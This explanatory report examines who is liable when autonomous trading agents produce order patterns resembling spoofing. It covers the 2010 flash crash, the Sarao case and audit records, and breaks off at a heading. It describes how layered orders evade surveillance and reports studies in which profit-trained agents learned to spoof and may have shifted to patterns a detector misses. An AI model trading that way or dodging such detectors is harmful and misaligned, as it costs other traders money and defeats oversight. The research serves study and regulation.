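# Who is responsible when autonomous agents' combined behavior looks like deliberate manipulation

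## What the problem is and who is involved

Market manipulation usually means trading that creates a false picture of supply or demand so that the trader can profit from how others react. Exchanges and governments forbid it. For most of the history of those rules, a suspicious order came from a person who either intended to manipulate the market or didn't.

Software now places many trading orders. An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents follow rules written by a programmer. Learning agents instead get their behavior from training on rewards or data, so they may trade in ways that no programmer wrote or foresaw. Researchers call such behavior emergent, and also use the word for patterns that arise only when several agents react to one another.

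Agents told only to make money can place a series of orders that looks like planned fraud. The people on the other side of those trades lose money. But much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, so investigators may find that people were harmed but no one they can hold responsible.

### How an order book works

An order book is an exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. More than half of financial markets use one, according to Gould and Bonart's *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015). A trader who sends an order commits to buy or sell up to some quantity at a stated price or better. If a matching offer is already in the book, the exchange's computer executes the trade at once, and traders call the order a market order. Otherwise the order, called a limit order, rests in the book until somebody trades against it or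 its owner cancels it.

Suppose the book for a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) looks like this:

| Side | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 30 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 20 |
| Sell | $100.01 | 10 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 12 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 25 |

Sellers are offering 10 contracts at $100.01, the lowest price available, and the most any buyer will pay is $100.00. The midpoint, a common measure of the price, is therefore $100.005. Someone who needs 15 contracts right away buys all 10 at $100.01 and 5 more at $100.02. The lowest remaining offer is now $100.02, so the midpoint has risen by half a cent.

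A price can also move without any trade. If a trader adds an order to sell 200 contracts at $100.03 to the original book, nobody buys from it, because cheaper offers come first. But the book now shows 260 contracts for sale against 37 wanted, and the buyers' share of the visible total has dropped from 38% to 12%. Another trader who sees this may suspect that a big seller is waiting, and replace a bid at $100.00 with a lower one. Other sellers may cut their prices to sell first. As traders react this way, the midpoint falls.

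There is good evidence that the state of the book helps to predict prices. Gould and Bonart studied ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014. They measured the imbalance between the queues at the best buying and selling prices, which is buy volume minus sell volume, divided by the sum of the two. In the original book above, the imbalance is (12 − 10) / (12 + 10), or about +0.09, a slight lean toward buyers. The imbalance helped to predict whether the midpoint would next go up or down for all ten stocks. The improvement over a model that ignored the imbalance was about 50–60% for low-priced stocks, where the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the price, and 10–30% for high-priced ones. This doesn't prove that the imbalance causes price changes, since a long queue of buyers often reflects real demand. But it explains why trading programs track the queues, which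 means they will also respond to misleading ones.

Other work is more relevant to orders that never trade. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a research survey, reports measurements in which a limit order moved prices about a quarter as far as a market order of the same size. Hautsch and Huang, whose work the survey describes, suspected that this happens because the new order immediately changes the balance of supply and demand, and because other traders treat its arrival as information and revise their plans. The effect can also reinforce itself. In a model from *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016), one extra buy order at the best price makes the simulated traders more optimistic, so they raise the prices of their orders, recalculate from the new balance and adjust again.

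### Spoofing and layering

Spoofing, in the wording of the 2010 US anti-spoofing statute, is bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The aim is usually to mislead others about supply or demand. In the example, a spoofer would place both the 200-contract sell order and a small order to buy, say, 5 contracts at $99.98. When the price falls, somebody sells to the small order. The spoofer has then paid three cents less per contract than the lowest asking price before the fall, and cancels the large order and waits for the price to recover. The gain on each round is trivial, but a computer can repeat the process thousands of times.

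Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at successive prices, such as 50 contracts each at $100.02, $100.03, $100.04 and $100.05 instead of a single block of 200.

Spoofers usually place the large orders some way back from the best price. Fabre and Challet (2025) explain why in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. An order at the front of the queue has the most obvious effect on the imbalance, but somebody may trade with it, and the spoofer does not want the contracts. An order further back is less likely to trade and can still move the price. It is also harder to detect. The 200-contract order above leaves the imbalance at the front of the book unchanged at +0.09, so surveillance software that checked only the front would miss it.

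Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the Coinbase exchange to predict how each new order would shift the price. They then calculated that a spoofer could have expected to profit from 31% of the large orders placed over four days. This suggests that opportunities for profitable spoofing are common, at least in lightly policed crypto markets, though it does not show how many of the orders were spoofs, because the calculation does not include traders' reasons for placing them. A program searching for profit can find such an opportunity without having a concept of fraud.

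Cancelling an order does not by itself prove manipulation. High-frequency firms send and cancel orders faster than a person can react, and a firm that quotes prices to both buyers and sellers has to withdraw its quotes when news arrives. The records of a spoofer and a nervous but honest dealer can look much alike. Under US futures law, the difference is what the trader intended.

### The ladder of mental states

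Scienter is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a fraud or manipulation rule requires, and the level of fault required varies from rule to rule. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, sets out five levels, from the easiest to prove to the hardest. He worked at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, but wrote in a personal capacity. The levels come from his paper, but most of the examples here are simple illustrations.

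1. Strict liability needs no proof of intent or carelessness. An adviser on futures trading who must register with the CFTC and fails to do so has broken the rule, even if he simply forgot.
2. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. A firm is negligent if it starts a trading program with a misplaced decimal point in the order size because nobody checked. Strictly this is a standard of conduct and not a state of mind.
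3. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A trader who passes on a rumor that a copper mine has closed, without caring whether it is true, is reckless. Some US courts also count a danger so obvious that the person must have known of it.
4. Intent means doing the act on purpose and knowing what it is. A broker has it if he tells a client that a purchase cost $101, knows that it cost $100, and keeps the difference.
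5. Specific intent means acting in order to bring about a particular result. A trader has it if he buys heavily in the last minute of the day to push up the closing price, because his other contracts pay out on that price.

The top two levels are easy to confuse. Suppose a trader buys a large quantity because he needs it and happens to drive the price up. He intended the purchase, but he did not commit price manipulation under US futures law, which requires that he aimed to create an artificial price. That aim is hard to prove, and the legal scholar Jerry Markham called manipulation "the unprosecutable crime". Recklessness is enough for manipulation by fraud or deceit, but spoofing, on Scopino's reading, requires more.

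None of these levels fits software well. Scopino points out that the statutes apply to "persons", meaning humans and business entities, and that courts look for a company's state of mind in the people who work for it. If an agent disrupts a market by itself, and the people who programmed and ran it neither intended the disruption nor recklessly disregarded the risk, claims under most rules against manipulation fail, because those rules require at least recklessness.

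### The people behind an agent, and who can pursue them

Three roles matter in deciding who is responsible. The designer is the person or company that builds or trains the agent. The deployer is the firm that runs it in the market or offers it to customers. The user gives the agent its goal and money but does not build or run it. A hedge fund that writes its own software is both designer and deployer. Attribution means legally treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to one of these parties.

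Four kinds of party can take action against the people involved, each with different powers. A criminal prosecutor can seek prison terms but must prove the case, including the state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. A market regulator such as the CFTC, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, can bring civil cases on a lower standard of proof and obtain fines and orders to stop. The exchange can discipline its members under its own rulebook and is often the first to see the pattern, but it usually has no power over a designer who only sold the software. Traders who lost money can sue for compensation if they can show who caused the loss.

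### How far agents trade on their own in late 2026

The answer depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Scopino notes that by early 2010, automated systems that pick and send orders without a person approving each one already accounted for more than half the volume in several major product groups at CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange operator. Agents built on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary English, are newer.

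Professional firms are holding that newer kind back from live decisions. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots* reports that 55% of the 131 managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer in February and March 2026 used AI in at least one investment process, mostly as an assistant. The industry had stopped well short of giving it real autonomy. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported much the same in late November. The traders in St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Even the more ambitious projects tend to stop before placing orders. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites the hedge fund company Man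 Group, whose AlphaGPT system invents trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data.

Retail brokers have moved faster. Ready-made trading agents for ordinary customers barely existed in mid-2025. By June 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, ten brokers and platforms had launched some form of agent access. Some agents could only look at an account, some drafted orders for the customer to approve, and some traded by themselves. In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app that can trade around the clock. Customers approve each trade by default but can switch this off. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents of their own, and those agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. Those uses include looking up market data, so the number of trades must be lower. In crypto,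 *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes the head of the analytics company Nansen predicting that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

So the professionals who call agentic trading a long way off are probably right about their own desks, and amateurs may get there first.

The law has not yet settled what either group is responsible for. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who relies on one is in much the same position as a customer who asks a friend or the internet. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that in June eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC what brokers and AI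 developers are responsible for and whether existing law is enough.

### The running case

In this invented incident, the price of a futures contract falls 4% in six minutes one afternoon and then recovers, and other traders lose $12 million. This is a small flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known one hit US markets in May 2010.

The exchange's records show that the agents of two firms and one retail customer together held 40% of the resting sell orders. They cancelled 98% of their large orders. Over the same minutes, they also had small buy orders, about half of which traded.

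| Party | Role | Share of resting sell orders | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Deployer | 20% | Tested its agent before use |
| Firm B | Deployer | 15% | Ignored two alerts from the exchange |
| Customer U | User | 5% | Typed only "make as much as you can" |
| Broker K | Deployer | None of its own | Supplied U's agent |
| Company D | Designer | None | Supplied A and B with the same model; had seen this pattern in its own tests and did not mention it |

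Neither U nor anyone at A, B, K or D asked for manipulation. But an investigator who had only the order records might well suspect a scheme, because a spoofer would also leave large orders on one side that almost never trade and small orders on the other side that often do.

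## Finding out what happened in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news could explain such a fall and recovery. Regulators published an explanation in under five months, but they took almost five years to charge anyone, and their explanation had not included the man they charged.

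### The official account

The fall hit both futures and shares, so the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings published on May 18, final findings on September 30, and recommendations the following February. Investigators first looked for simple explanations. By May 18 they had found no sign of a "fat finger" error (a trader typing the wrong number), hacking or terrorism, but they could not completely rule these out, according to CU Times' *No Fat Finger in Market Drop* (2010).

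The September report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades at CME. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* relays a Reuters report that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. The seller's automated program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

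Traders use volume targets like this to avoid swamping the market, so that the program sells little when little is trading. But volume can rise without any new buyers. High-frequency firms bought many of the program's contracts in the first minutes. These firms hold only small positions, so they soon wanted to sell. With few other buyers, they bought from and resold to one another, which the staff called a "hot potato" effect. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. These trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

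A hypothetical example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that 10,000 contracts a minute trade for other reasons, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Each minute's volume is then 10,000 plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume. If *k* is 1, volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640, though no investor wants to buy more than before. If *k* is above about 11, volume and selling keep growing until something stops the feedback.

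Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The staff described two liquidity crises, periods when sellers could find almost no buyers. One was this collapse of buying in the E-mini. The other affected individual shares and continued after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so much, and customers' sell orders were filled at whatever bids remained, some as low as a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

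Nothing in this account involves manipulation. FOW reported that the two agencies had been satisfied since the spring that the large seller was only hedging. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he blamed nervous markets, scarce buyers and the links between exchanges as well as the sell program.

### Was the large seller to blame?

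CME's owner, CME Group (2010), defended its customer the day after the report came out. It called the sales legitimate hedging, entered in small quantities. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and more than half were sold while the price was rising. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

These figures are good evidence against a charge of misconduct, but weaker evidence that the program didn't cause the crash. A contract that ten firms resell to one another counts ten times in the volume but needs only one buyer who will keep it. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with what the market's middlemen could hold. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of May 3 to 6, across more than 15,000 accounts. The accounts whose business was buying and selling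 all day never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. As prices fell, accounts building up a lasting short position sold 33,944 more contracts than accounts building up a lasting long one bought. The program's 35,000 sales were about as large as that gap.

So the sell program could have overwhelmed the middlemen even though it was a small part of the day's trading. But the paper isn't independent support for the staff report, because an early version of it supplied part of the staff's analysis, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

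High-frequency firms were also obvious suspects. The same researchers measured how the holdings of the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts changed, second by second, as the price moved. They found no significant change in that relationship while the price was falling. Shortly before the pause, though, these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. If their selling made the crash worse, it was because the same strategy that had been harmless from Monday to Wednesday became harmful in Thursday's different market conditions.

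### Sarao's orders and the case against him

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London through a company with no other employees. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accused him of manipulating the contract's price for years, including on the day of the crash. The charges surprised the exchange, and CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a staff report that placed the triggering event in the E-mini market.

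Sarao had worked with programmers to build a layering program. It placed four to six very large sell orders one price step apart, usually starting at least three or four steps above the best asking price. When the price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, within half a second on average, so other traders could see the orders but almost never trade against them. Over about five years the program placed 19,888 of these orders, and only 90 traded even in part.

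The details of May 6 come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). Sarao ran the program for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes that day, including an unbroken stretch from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. During that stretch it kept five sell orders totaling 3,000 contracts in the book, and at about 2:13 it added a sixth that brought the total to 3,600. These orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book, and by 2:40 they were almost as large as the entire buy side. Over the day the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and 81 contracts traded. Sarao also placed 135 sell orders by hand, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before anyone could trade against them.

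In November 2016 Navinder Singh Sarao settled the CFTC's civil case against him and admitted all its allegations. The court ordered him to pay a penalty of $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in profits, and banned him permanently from trading on US-regulated futures markets. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time, citing his cooperation.

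None of these sanctions depended on the size of the crash, and no judge had to decide whether he caused it. The $12.9 million equals, to the cent, the profits that the court attributed to three of his spoofing techniques over several years, and the penalty is exactly twice that.

### Was it unlawful, did it cause the crash, and could he have foreseen it?

His conduct was plainly unlawful. In 2009 he had written to a programmer that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down", and had asked for a function that would cancel an order if the price came close to it. Even Aldrich, a researcher who doubts that he caused the crash, called the spoofing allegations "100 percent correct" in UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’*.

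The anti-spoofing statute did not apply on May 6. Congress passed it two months after the crash, and the court counted spoofing violations only from July 2011, when it took effect. For the day of the crash, the court relied on older bans on manipulation. It found that Sarao had the ability to influence the price, specifically intended to do so, and caused an artificial price. But a price can be artificial even if it is off by only one minimum increment, so this finding is little evidence that he caused the 5% fall.

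Whether Sarao caused the crash is much more doubtful. He admitted that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The court then cited the regulators' preliminary findings that an imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash. Sarao's admission is good evidence about his own orders but not about the later steps, because he could not know how thousands of other traders and programs had reacted.

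The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. The times below combine the complaint with the staff report.

| New York time | Large sell program | Sarao | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:17 | Not yet started | Layering program on | Falling with the wider market |
| 2:32 | Starts | Layering program still on | Still falling |
| 2:40 | Selling | Layering program off, manual orders continue | About to drop steeply |
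| 2:41–2:44 | Selling | Manual orders | Falls 3% |
| 2:45 | Selling | Last manual orders | Falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds, then a five-second pause |
| After 2:45:33 | Sells the remaining contracts | No spoof orders mentioned | Recovers |

According to the CFTC's own complaint, the price typically rebounded when Sarao switched the program off. But on May 6, the price collapsed a minute after he removed 3,600 sell contracts from the order book. This counts against the idea that his layered orders were holding the price down. However, he was still placing large orders manually, and two hours of apparent selling pressure could already have driven buyers away.

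Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect of orders like Sarao's. They reconstructed the ten visible price levels on each side of the book, millisecond by millisecond. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outweighed buy orders by far more than usual, but only deep in the book, roughly where Sarao's orders sat. The first four levels were fairly balanced. Using data from 34 trading days, the researchers then estimated how an imbalance at each depth was related to the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at levels four to seven was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with a fall of about 500 basis points in the crash. A more elaborate model, which let effects build up over about two minutes, also gave tiny estimates. The estimates for those levels lost most or all of their statistical significance when the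 researchers left out May 6, as one would expect if Sarao had been very active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

A deliberately generous calculation gives a similar answer. If the estimate is scaled up to 3,600 contracts and the full effect repeats every five seconds for the 143 minutes that the program ran without a break, the total is about 35 basis points, or a fourteenth of the crash.

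The court found a larger effect than this. While the layering program was on, the price dropped by an average of about 2.5 basis points, which is more than one step. But Sarao chose when to turn the program on, and may have chosen moments when he expected a fall. Even if the program caused all of that average drop, 2.5 basis points is a two-hundredth of the fall on May 6.

The best counterargument is that averages from ordinary days may not describe a market that buyers were already leaving. Some programs may have monitored the deep levels of the order book and stopped trading when the imbalance grew too large. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this after the fact. They also found preliminary evidence that trade reports for a large S&P 500 fund ran up to 90 seconds late as prices fell. These delays may have given traders another reason to withdraw.

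The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used can't resolve the dispute, because they leave out orders that never traded. They would include only 81 contracts from the layering program's whole day of activity. Their paper does show a large selling imbalance in completed trades alone, without counting unfilled spoof orders. The sell program and a market already short of buyers were probably enough to cause the crash, and Sarao's orders may have made it slightly worse.

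He almost certainly could not have foreseen the crash. According to the complaint, he used the layering program on at least 442 trading days, and only one of them became known for a flash crash. He did foresee and want small, false price movements that would cost other traders money. That is a serious wrong, but a different one from wiping out nearly $1 trillion of market value for a few minutes. Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody in the market could have predicted that his trading would have such an effect.

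### The records an inquiry needs

The argument over Sarao has lasted partly because each group of outside researchers had only some of the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade but not the unfilled orders. Aldrich and colleagues could see the unfilled orders, but only as anonymous totals at each price. An inquiry into trading by autonomous agents needs both kinds of data, among other things.

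| Record | What investigators can learn from it | Why it mattered in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Every order, change and cancellation | Whether a trader kept showing orders that almost never traded | Sarao's program made 81,000 changes for 81 contracts traded |
| Account and trader identifiers | Which orders belong together | The public book merged all orders at the same price |
| Algorithm identifiers | Which program chose an order, or whether a person did | Sarao mixed automated and manual orders |
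| Synchronized clocks | Who acted first | Share orders in New Jersey reacted to Chicago futures prices within 7 or 8 milliseconds |
| Software or model version, settings and inputs | How the program would behave if the inputs changed | Researchers could not obtain the algorithms active that day |
| Messages, test results and alerts | What the people involved knew and wanted | Sarao's emails revealed his purpose |

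The US Consolidated Audit Trail supplies much of the data needed to reconstruct an event like the flash crash in the stock market. SEC staff had struggled to piece the crash together from separate sources, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the securities exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the trail. Brokers must report their orders to it. It tracks each order in listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives or creates the order, through every change and every transfer between firms, until the order trades or is cancelled. It also links each customer's orders across brokers.

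The consolidated audit trail has gaps that matter here. The SEC's rule did not require an identifier for the algorithm behind an order. The original plan let brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, several times longer than the market in New Jersey needed to react to trading in Chicago. The trail also does not cover futures, so it would have missed trading in the E-mini. Investigators of futures trading depend mainly on the exchange's own records. CME requires each electronic order to carry an identifier for the operator and a mark showing whether a person or an automated system sent it.

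EU rules that took effect in January 2018 go further on algorithms, requiring exchanges to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm generated each one, and who is responsible. Firms separately report which person or algorithm decided to make a trade and which one chose how to carry it out. The 2018 rules also required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within a tenth of a millisecond of official time, and required firms to record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it.

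An algorithm flag identifies a program but doesn't show why it behaved as it did. The same flag may refer to different programs at different firms, because each firm assigns its own. If an agent keeps training while it trades, its behavior can change from one day to the next while its code and flag stay the same, so investigators would need a saved copy of the model as it was during the incident.

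### What the records would show in the running case

The running case concerns a futures contract, so the Consolidated Audit Trail would not contain it. Investigators could still use the exchange's order records to link the 40% of resting sell orders to Firm A, Firm B and Customer U, and to count how often each party's small buy orders traded while its own large sell orders were in the book. If the clocks were accurate, they could also check whether B's agent repeatedly acted just after A's, as it might if it was reacting to A's agent.

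EU-style flags would confirm that agents, not people, chose the orders. They would not show that A and B were running the same model from Company D, since each firm would have registered it under its own code. Investigators would have to get that from the firms' contracts and software records. Other important facts are also missing from the trading data. The exchange should have a record of the two alerts that B ignored, and Broker K's logs should contain U's instruction to "make as much as you can". The evidence that D had already seen the pattern is in D's test results, which D may not volunteer.

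Proving that the agents caused the $12 million loss would be harder. Their share of the sell side was larger than Sarao's, but his case shows that a large share is not enough. The effect of the orders also depends on how close they were to the best price and how many real buyers were left. If A, B and K had saved the right versions of their agents, investigators could replay the afternoon without the large sell orders. But they would have to guess how everyone else would have traded, so the defendants' experts could dispute the estimate.

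At this stage, an investigator could say who placed the orders, but not how much of the fall those orders caused or why the agents placed them. Sarao explained his purpose in emails to his programmers, but neither U nor anyone at A or B asked for large orders that would never trade, so the explanation has to come from how the agents learned to trade.

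## How trading agents learn to manipulate without being told to

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The programmer decides what the agent can observe (the state), what it can do (the actions) and how to score the outcome (the reward). For a trading agent, the state might include the shares it holds and the balance of the order book. The actions might be buying, selling, placing an order and cancelling one, and the reward is usually profit. The programmer doesn't specify which action to take in which state. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, and training makes it choose the actions that score well more often.

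An action's score includes what it leads to. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate, called Q, for each action in each state:

Q(state, action) = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The value of a state is the Q of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After every action, the agent moves its Q estimate for that action part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. An action that earns nothing itself can therefore end up with a high Q if it tends to lead to a state where profit is easier to make.

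### Why a large order can score well

A large order that never trades can be such an action. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) estimated how often orders at the best price traded in six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. For Intel, a sell order traded within one second 2.2% of the time when buy and sell orders were roughly balanced, and 5.6% when buy orders dominated.

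Suppose an agent holds one Intel share, earns a reward of $1 if it sells the share within two seconds, and has a discount factor γ of 0.99. Suppose also that when the agent places a large buy order, the order book is always buy-heavy by the next second, when the agent cancels the order.

| Plan | Chance of a sale in the first second | Chance of a sale in the next second | Q of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
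| Offer the share both times | 2.22% | 2.17% | 4.4 cents |
| Place a large buy order, cancel it, then offer the share | 0% | 5.61% | 5.6 cents |

The large order earns nothing by itself but has the higher Q. Its main risk is that somebody sells to it. In a balanced book, an Intel buy order traded within a second 2.1% of the time. At that rate, the large order still has the higher Q unless an unwanted purchase costs the agent more than about 56 cents.

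This calculation includes other traders' reactions only as a higher chance of a sale, and it has no term for misleading them. The result also depends on the stock. Apple orders traded so often that two honest attempts (24%) beat one attempt in a tilted book (19%).

### Byrd's experiment

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent trained only on profit would discover spoofing. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred sent orders at random around their own estimates of the stock's value, and another 500 traded when the market price differed from their estimates. The remaining ten imitated high-frequency firms and predicted the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders, so a misleading order could fool only them.

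Byrd also built a spoofing detector. He programmed a spoofer by hand, ran it for 1,160 simulated trading days (200 of them in an honest mode), and split every trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions. He then trained a neural network to score each sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The network used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. When tested on about 520,000 sequences not used in training, it wrongly flagged 36 and missed one.

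The learning agent could buy a fixed quantity at once, place a buy order slightly below the market price, cancel its open orders, replace them, sell everything it owned, or do nothing. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Its reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it sold its holding, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained each version for ten simulated days, measured its results over ten more, and repeated this process ten times.

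| Trader | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score | Average daily loss of each slower order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learning agent without resting orders or cancellation | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Learning agent with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| The same, with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
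| The same, with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

With only three actions (buy at once, sell, do nothing), the agent made a modest and fairly steady profit. With all six actions, it produced sequences that the network scored as spoofing and profited mainly at the expense of the traders who read the order book. Byrd concluded that it had learned to spoof. The table shows the version that placed 2,500 shares at a time. Versions that placed 1,000 to 2,000 shares averaged between $96,000 and $121,000 a day. The agent also had rare, very large losses, probably when somebody traded against its big orders.

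At least in this market, the agent's profit was a very poor measure of the harm, because the order-book traders lost far more than the agent gained. Multiplying the averages by the number of traders of each type gives a combined loss of about $7 million a day for the ten order-book traders from the 2,500-share version's presence. The agent kept less than 1% of that, and the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book.

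Byrd then tried to steer the agent away from spoofing. His main method, reward shaping, multiplied the reward for each profitable sale during training by one minus the spoofing score of the agent's last 20 actions. A $1,000 profit that followed a sequence scored at 0.8 counted as $200. The alternative, action reranking, added each possible action to the recent history before each move, scored the resulting sequence, and made the suspicious actions less likely. It did not change the reward.

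Both methods cut the spoofing score by about 90% or more and left the agent with roughly a third of the profit in the table, which is only about a sixth of what the most profitable unsteered version made.

The steered agents may not have stopped misleading other traders. They still earned about 50 times as much as the three-action agent, and the slower order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much as they did when trading alongside that agent. Resting orders may just be worth a lot to an honest trader. But training may also have moved the agents toward order sequences that had a similar effect and that the detector didn't recognize. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behavior the detector recognizes.

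### How much the programmer supplied

Byrd's agent put the sequence together itself, but from actions that were well suited to spoofing. Byrd had chosen the size of its resting orders and their distance from the best price, and had already checked that hand-written rules could spoof profitably with the same actions.

The earlier paper *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) includes spoofing among the trader's available actions. The trader moves across a small grid of portfolios toward a target, and one cell is blocked because nobody will take the other side of the trade. A spoofing action can move the blockage. From one cell, reaching the target takes two steps with spoofing and four without, so the best strategy includes spoofing when both kinds of action cost the same.

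Raising the cost of manipulative actions from 1 to as much as 4.53 removed them from the best strategy in every cell. Making them unreliable did not, since spoofing remained among the best actions in several cells even with a 10% chance of moving the blockage. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose a grid in which manipulation could be worthwhile, and acknowledge that it might not be in a more complex one. Their results are better evidence about incentives than about whether agents discover manipulation on their own. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), by Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, provides even weaker evidence about discovery, because its "manipulator" earns a bonus for changing its position and cannot move prices.

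Cartea and colleagues modeled a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. It can place a small or large order on either side, trade at once or do nothing. No action is labeled spoofing, although the model builds in half of the tactic by making large orders disappear after one step. They showed mathematically that for some range of attitudes to risk, the best strategy places a large order on one side and then a small one on the other. The conditions for this result held for every Nasdaq stock they tested. The best strategy spoofs more often when the market maker is more willing to hold unwanted shares. The range of attitudes for which spoofing pays shrinks as the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrows.

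In some situations, an agent using the best strategy gains when its large order is filled, because the imbalanced order book makes it easier to resell the shares. The US definition of spoofing requires an intent to cancel before execution, so it fits this behavior poorly.

This proof concerns the best possible strategy, which a real agent may never find. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) compared simulated AI traders with the best possible strategy. The traders' behavior broadly matched that strategy but fell short of it in some conditions.

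### A test of pump-and-dump trading

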